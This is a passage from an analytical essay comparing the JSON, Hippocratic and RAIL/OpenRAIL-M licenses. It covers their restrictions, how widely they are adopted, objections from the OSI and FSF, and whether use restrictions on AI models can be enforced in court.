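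Four months later, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, who worked for the RAIL Initiative and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, cleared up one of these points in *Responsible AI Licenses* (2023), writing that "Enforcement is not a duty." Everyone who redistributes a model can enforce its restrictions but may choose not to. Muñoz Ferrandis hoped that as more licenses reused the same terms, they would become a norm that people respected without being sued. That is a reasonable account of how the GPL and MIT licenses came to work, but the column did not change the wording of OpenRAIL-M or settle whether a victim can sue.

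### A tool that picks people for deportation

Suppose a contractor builds a tool that selects people for deportation and sells it to an immigration agency. This is close to the work for ICE that Ehmke wanted to obstruct. If the contractor had used a component covered by one of these licenses, the effect on the tool would depend on which license it was.

Under the JSON License, the contractor would call the tool good because it helps the government enforce the law, while the people on the list would call it evil. The license provides no way to decide between them, just as it provides none for the National Security Agency's surveillance.

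The core text of the Hippocratic License 3.0, as ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces it, does not mention immigration, but several clauses might apply. One forbids discrimination based on nationality. Immigration law treats citizens and foreigners differently by design, so a literal reading could forbid almost any work on deportation, while a narrower one would forbid only singling out people from particular countries. Another clause forbids subjecting anyone to "arbitrary arrest, detention, or exile." The contractor could answer that the agency makes the arrests and follows legal procedures. The license also covers indirect acts "through agents or assigns," but a customer is not obviously the contractor's agent. A court would have to examine how the tool selects people and how fairly the agency treats them.

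If the developer had added the optional law enforcement module, the contractor could not use the code even for its own payroll, because the contractor, like Chef, sells to a law enforcement agency.

The last restriction on OpenRAIL-M's list covers the tool directly, because it forbids generating information for use in "administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes." A list of people to deport is such information, whether or not the deportations are lawful or fair. If the tool made final decisions without human review, it would probably also break the rule against fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. The contractor could still use the same model to write its office emails, because the license restricts particular uses of the model, regardless of the company's other business.

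Read literally, the item's clear wording also forbids a legal aid group from using the model to draft a refugee's asylum application. The clause's examples, such as profiling people to predict fraud or crime, suggest that the drafters were thinking of screening tools, but the clause is not limited to them. The RAIL Initiative advises users with a harmless but forbidden purpose to ask the licensor for an exception, as IBM's lawyers had to do with Crockford.

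### Adoption and tracking

RAIL has reached far more projects than either of the earlier licenses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, counted 209 RAIL-licensed repositories on Hugging Face in September 2022, about 1% of those with a license. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24%. Image generators were the most common type, largely because of Stable Diffusion. Anyone who publishes a modified version of Stable Diffusion has to keep the restrictions, so many of these repositories have them because the original model's developers chose them. Sonar also attributes RAIL's spread to the RAIL Initiative's partnership with Hugging Face and to requests for ethical restrictions from AI practitioners themselves.

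In a 2025 follow-up, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on the same site. They report that 12.1% of models have licenses with use restrictions and 61.5% have open-source licenses. These must be shares of the roughly 650,000 models that have any license, because 61.5% of 1.7 million is over a million. About 79,000 models therefore have licenses with use restrictions, which is under 5% of all those examined.

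The paper describes this as continued growth. The number of models did almost double in 16 months, but their share of licensed models fell by half. McDuff and Danish Contractor, who co-wrote the paper, are members of the RAIL Initiative. The paper defines the category broadly, counting any license with use restrictions, whether or not it calls itself a RAIL, so Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are included. Llama's license also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, so it would not qualify as an OpenRAIL. The earlier study listed Llama 2 separately, and adding it to that study's RAIL count would make the fall in share slightly steeper.

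By May 2025, some leading developers had turned away from use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied them to its V3 model but released R1, its reasoning model, under MIT. Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral, Microsoft's Phi and IBM's Granite all had open-source licenses without such clauses, though Stable Diffusion switched to an open-source license and then returned to a RAIL. The deportation contractor therefore had several capable models to choose from whose licenses had no terms about immigration. Although training a large model is expensive, a licensor has little power over users who can download a comparable one for free.

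Some developers still choose to write their own restrictions. In March 2024, the RAIL Initiative put a license generator online with ten mandatory clauses and fifteen optional ones. People used it to create 308 licenses in 14 months. Rules against deception, lawbreaking and malware were the most popular. Nearly half of the licenses covered source code, even though most well-known RAILs apply only to models.

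None of these figures show whether anyone obeys the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues conclude that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking." Existing scanners can detect that a program contains licensed code, but not that its owner is using it to profile asylum seekers. The paper suggests public reporting of violations, hidden fingerprints that identify a model, and watermarks in its output. A fingerprint could show that the deportation tool runs on a particular model, but only if an investigator had access to the tool. McDuff and colleagues expect that, without a reliable way to trace misuse, some developers will instead make their models perform badly at forbidden tasks.

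## The objections shared by all three, and the replies

Most of RAIL's critics object to the restrictions themselves, so neither better tracking nor full compliance would satisfy them. Their arguments also apply to the JSON License and the Hippocratic License, but are not equally strong against all three.

### Whether the licenses count as open source

In September 2019, days after Ehmke released the Hippocratic License, the OSI said it was not open source. According to *The Great Open Source Divide* from It's FOSS, Ehmke thanked the OSI for pointing this out and then called it an "open source problem." She told Wired that the Open Source Definition was "horribly dated."

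According to MetaFilter's *Primum Non Nocere* (2019), the OSI's reason was the rule against discriminating against persons or groups. Perens, who wrote that rule, thought the license broke a different one, on fields of endeavor. *The Hippocratic License*, the draft FAQ for the license's website, denies both charges, though its answer to whether the license is open source was "TODO." It argues that the license targets specific activities, so people in any group or field may use the software. This defense is weak, because one of the OSI's examples of a field of endeavor, genetic research, is an activity. Several optional modules in version 3.0 also exclude categories of people, such as anyone who trades with Myanmar's junta.

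Ehmke made a broader case in March 2020, while running for the OSI's board. On the OSI's license mailing list, the programmer Drew DeVault had argued that ethical source was plainly not open source and should develop its own terminology. Ehmke (2020), in *Thoughts on the subject of ethical licenses*, replied that the OSI had defined open-source licenses, not open source. She wrote that younger developers think of open source as writing code in public and accepting help from strangers, and that many of them pick a license from a menu on GitHub. She said that, if elected, she would push for a way to revise the OSI's definition, and then for new wording on fields of endeavor that no longer protected "evil people."

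Ehmke also claimed that the OSI's licenses serve users rather than creators. Rick Moen replied on the list that nearly the whole Open Source Definition protects developers. This is fair, since the rights to modify and republish code matter most to people who write it. DeVault was willing to let ethical source experiment, but not with open source, which was "too important." The OSI was also under commercial pressure. In the week Ehmke released her license, *Don't just do something, stand there!* (Brasseur, 2019) described a venture capitalist's call to change the definition so that companies could charge for more uses of their code. Making an exception for human rights would have made it harder for the OSI to refuse a commercial exception.

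Ehmke and Tobie Langel, the movement's other candidate, both lost. In *Thoughts on the Ethical Source Movement and the 2020 OSI Board Elections*, Ehmke wrote that together they had won votes from 35% of the voting members. Russell Nelson objected that this double-counted the 11% who had voted for both, which would reduce the figure to about 24%. Langel said he was asking the OSI only to take seriously a concern that many open-source developers shared, not to change its definition.

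The RAIL Initiative avoided this dispute by conceding that its licenses are not open source in the OSI's sense. It wants them to be for datasets and models "what open software licenses are to code." The name "OpenRAIL" still invites confusion, and the OSI hosted a webinar called *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* The webinar's announcement argued that openness alone does nothing about negligent or malicious uses of AI. *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, an essay on the OSI's website, called RAIL's founding paper required reading but questioned whether giving up the most permissive licenses was worth it.

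The OSI's Open Source AI Definition, released in October 2024, requires that people be allowed to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, which rules out OpenRAIL-M. The OSI was more lenient about training data, which developers must describe in detail but need not always release. The FSF does not accept that compromise. *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a post on the OSI's forum, reports this with approval.

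The dispute over the name "open source" hurt the Hippocratic License most, because Ehmke wanted to change what the term meant and failed. RAIL became much more widespread without the label.

### Freedom 0 and moral conditions

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) objects to the restrictions in these licenses, whatever the licenses are called. Its April 2026 blog post "RAIL: Nonfree and unethical" argues that people who want software to reduce injustice should oppose restrictions on its use, and that such restrictions also stop people from using a program for the common good. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the post at length. The post adds that RAIL does not require developers to release what users need to control a machine-learning system, including the training data, the trained model and the source code. A company can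 therefore call its license responsible while keeping power over its users.

This is a reasonable complaint about RAIL's name, but a weaker argument against use restrictions. Apache 2.0 doesn't require anyone to release training data or source code either, and the FSF accepts it as a free license. If a developer released both under RAIL's restrictions, the FSF would still object.

The FSF instead recommends strong copyleft licenses and well-funded organizations to enforce them. Mitchell replies that copyleft is itself an ethically motivated rule. By his account, activists have long read "for any purpose" as ruling out a ban on military use, but have "bent over backward" to avoid reading it as ruling out copyleft. In his view, the Open Source Definition is a political document written after the licenses it described, so quoting it does not settle whether ethical licenses are a good idea.

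Mitchell is right that copyleft has a moral purpose. But the GPL lets anyone run a program privately for any reason and requires them to share the source code only if they pass the program on, whereas all three ethical licenses restrict running it. The FSF can therefore defend copyleft without pretending that licenses are morally neutral. It still has to explain why the freedom to run a program should outweigh the harm a particular user does with it.

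In the 2020 mailing-list debate, Van Lindberg, a lawyer, compared software freedom to the rights in the US Bill of Rights, which principled people defend even for those they detest. Chris Travers, who had lived and worked in about six countries, wrote that people in Southeast Asia want different things from families and businesses than Western activists do, and that 2,500 years of philosophy had produced no agreement about justice. These arguments are strongest against "Good, not Evil" and weaker against RAIL's narrower clauses, since people who disagree about justice can still agree that a realistic fake video needs a label.

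DeVault, like Perens, expected abusers to ignore the license. Ehmke answered that Palantir's lawyers would not consider software under an ethical license. She thought they would worry less about a lawsuit than about the publicity if someone discovered Palantir was using such software to support ICE.

Lindberg doubted that the Hippocratic License covered Palantir. Version 2.0 forbade uses that broke human rights laws, but such uses are already illegal, and Palantir was selling a legal product whatever ICE did with it. Version 3.0 largely fixes this by listing its own rules. OpenRAIL-M's ban on breaking the law has the weakness Lindberg described, but its ban on immigration uses applies even when those uses are legal.

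Freedom 0 can also shape what developers think they can do about misuse. David Gray Widder and colleagues conducted eleven interviews in an open-source project that makes deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people, for *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022). The developers' commitment to Freedom 0, along with a belief that technology is neutral and its spread inevitable, shaped which responsibilities they accepted and what they thought they could do. Widder and colleagues distinguish between harms caused by how a system is built and harms caused by how people use it. Public code lets outsiders find and fix the first kind but does little about misuse.

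Eleven interviews in one project can't show how common this attitude is, or that a different license would have changed it, but they fit Ehmke's remark that developers feel helpless when they learn who is using their code. DeVault suggested remedies that need no new license, such as banning bad actors from a project's discussions and rejecting their contributions. Bad actors would lose the project's help but could still use the software.

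### Mixing licenses and staying within the rules

Code under any of the three licenses is hard to combine with code under the GPL. The GPL forbids anyone who passes on a program to add further restrictions, while RAIL requires them to pass on its restrictions. Users of ccBT, a BitTorrent program, are told to comply with both GPL version 2 and a RAIL license. Its documentation says the GPL allows use for any purpose, but also refers users to a list of prohibited purposes. The program's owners may offer their own code on any terms, but anyone else who redistributes it can't easily satisfy both licenses.

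In 2023, Slashdot's *The FSF Condemns Unauthorized Derivatives of GNU Licenses* reported the FSF's objection to developers who attach extra restrictions to its licenses. The conflict is most serious for the JSON and Hippocratic licenses, because developers apply them to small libraries that other programs include. RAIL-licensed models cause less trouble because people can usually keep model weights in a separate file from the code that runs them.

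RAIL has more trouble with differing lists of restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* examines the RAIL Initiative's license generator, whose fifteen optional clauses allow 32,768 different lists. A company that combines two models may have to follow both lists and pass both on to its customers. In *Position*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues accept that the clauses need standardizing. Prewritten clauses help because a lawyer who has studied one can recognize it in the next license, but they don't help with licenses like Llama's, whose developers write their own terms.

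Even a user with no harmful plans may struggle to tell whether a use is allowed. Version 2.0 of the Hippocratic License applied whichever country's human rights law was most protective. DeVault, who runs SourceHut, a site where programmers store and share code, asked whether he would be in breach if he put SourceHut's software under the license, some country banned Bitcoin for wasting electricity, and a user there uploaded Bitcoin's source code. Ehmke replied that version 2.1 would clarify the point.

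The lawyer Kate Downing argued in a July 2023 article, "AI Licensing Can't Balance 'Open' with 'Responsible,'" that vagueness would probably make some of RAIL's restrictions unenforceable in court. Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, praised Downing's proposals for closing gaps in RAIL's enforcement terms but rejected this claim. Courts strike down vague criminal laws because people must obey them whether or not they agreed to them, but in a contract dispute, judges normally interpret an unclear term, often with a dictionary. If they found the whole agreement too indefinite to enforce, the user would have no license.

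Mitchell sees vagueness as a drafting choice that makes companies avoid anything the license might forbid. He argues that if vague terms were void, IBM would have ignored "Good, not Evil" instead of asking Crockford for permission.

This is a convincing answer to Downing, but it confirms the complaint about lawful users, since IBM was one. People can also avoid a clause without believing it is valid. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, warn that even unenforceable terms can discourage honest research without stopping bad actors. Their example is Llama 3.2, whose terms forbid removing its safety measures and make no exception for researchers who want to test them. They also consider blanket bans on using AI for medical diagnosis arguably harmful to society. OpenRAIL-M's ban on providing medical advice has a similar drawback.

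### Who could sue, and on what grounds

An owner who wants to stop a forbidden use can sue for copyright infringement or for breach of contract. Copyright binds everyone, including people who never saw the license, while a contract binds only those who agreed to it. An open-source license relies on copyright, since a user who breaks its conditions loses permission to copy the work.

Copyright clearly protects the human-written code that the JSON and Hippocratic licenses cover, but Henderson and Lemley think that US copyright law probably does not protect model weights in most cases. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, and compares a person who prompts an AI system to a customer giving instructions to an artist. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automatic process sets the billions of individual numbers that make up the weights. The law also excludes procedures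 and methods of operation, which is roughly what weights are.

One counterargument is that copyright protects the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, which people can't read either. Henderson and Lemley reply that those ones and zeros come from code that a person wrote. A developer could instead claim copyright in the training data as a collection, but most developers do not own that data, and gathering whatever is on the internet takes little creativity.

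If Henderson and Lemley are right, RAIL's drafters gave up their strongest legal claim when they moved from code to weights, though that claim is still available under RAIL licenses for source code.

Contract law is a less reliable substitute. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, a doctrine called preemption. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York used it to reject a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying lyrics Genius didn't own. Other courts are more willing to enforce such terms. Henderson and Lemley expect rules about responsible use to fare better than rules against competing with the developer, because rules such as a ban on impersonation protect something other than the right to copy. Specific rules are the most likely to be enforced, which favors RAIL's narrower clauses over Crockford's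 sentence.

A contract also has to bind the person who causes the harm. Researchers regularly re-upload models under different licenses, even when they have no right to. Someone who downloads such a copy has not agreed to the original restrictions, and if copyright does not protect the model, the original developer may have no claim against them.

Henderson and Lemley reported that, as of early 2025, no model developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms. Stable Diffusion's developers had not sued the many people who used it to make sexual images of others without their consent, though this seemed an ideal test case because the model's license forbids harassment. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued companies behind websites that used modified open models to make such images, but relied on California's business law rather than a license.

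Developers have reason to avoid suing, because many of them collected training data from websites whose terms may have forbidden it, and a lawsuit over their own terms could set a precedent that hurts them. Victims have a stronger motive to sue but may lack the right. Mitchell pointed to a lawsuit in which the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that had bought Vizio televisions, argued that it could enforce the GPL even though it had not written the code. A person harassed with a RAIL-licensed model might try a similar argument. The Hippocratic License 3.0 explicitly gives victims a right to sue, so they would not need that argument.

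RAIL's supporters usually reply that a license can deter people without a lawsuit. Large organizations have lawyers who read licenses, and they comply to avoid expensive litigation and bad publicity. Henderson and Lemley partly agree. They note that a company may obey terms it could defeat in court, and they have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their own terms. But deterrence works best on companies with something to lose, and an anonymous person making fake sexual images at home has little reason to worry about a license.

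Hosting platforms can act faster than courts. Google Code banned a project over "Good, not Evil" without a lawsuit, and a site like Hugging Face could likewise remove a model whose uploader had deleted the RAIL restrictions. Removal would not affect people who had already downloaded the model. A formal takedown notice under US law also depends on a copyright claim, so it raises the same doubts about whether copyright covers weights. A platform can avoid that problem by acting under its own rules, but then it is enforcing those rules rather than the license.

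Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid, much as Perens told Ehmke to lobby for better laws. They acknowledge that the First Amendment limits what US lawmakers can do about hate speech and disinformation, and that a private license might go further.

California has combined the two approaches for one narrow purpose. Its AI Transparency Act requires certain AI providers to oblige their licensees by contract to preserve a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A provider that learns that a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the license within 96 hours. OpenRAIL-M might need rewriting before such a provider could use it, because its copyright grant is "irrevocable".
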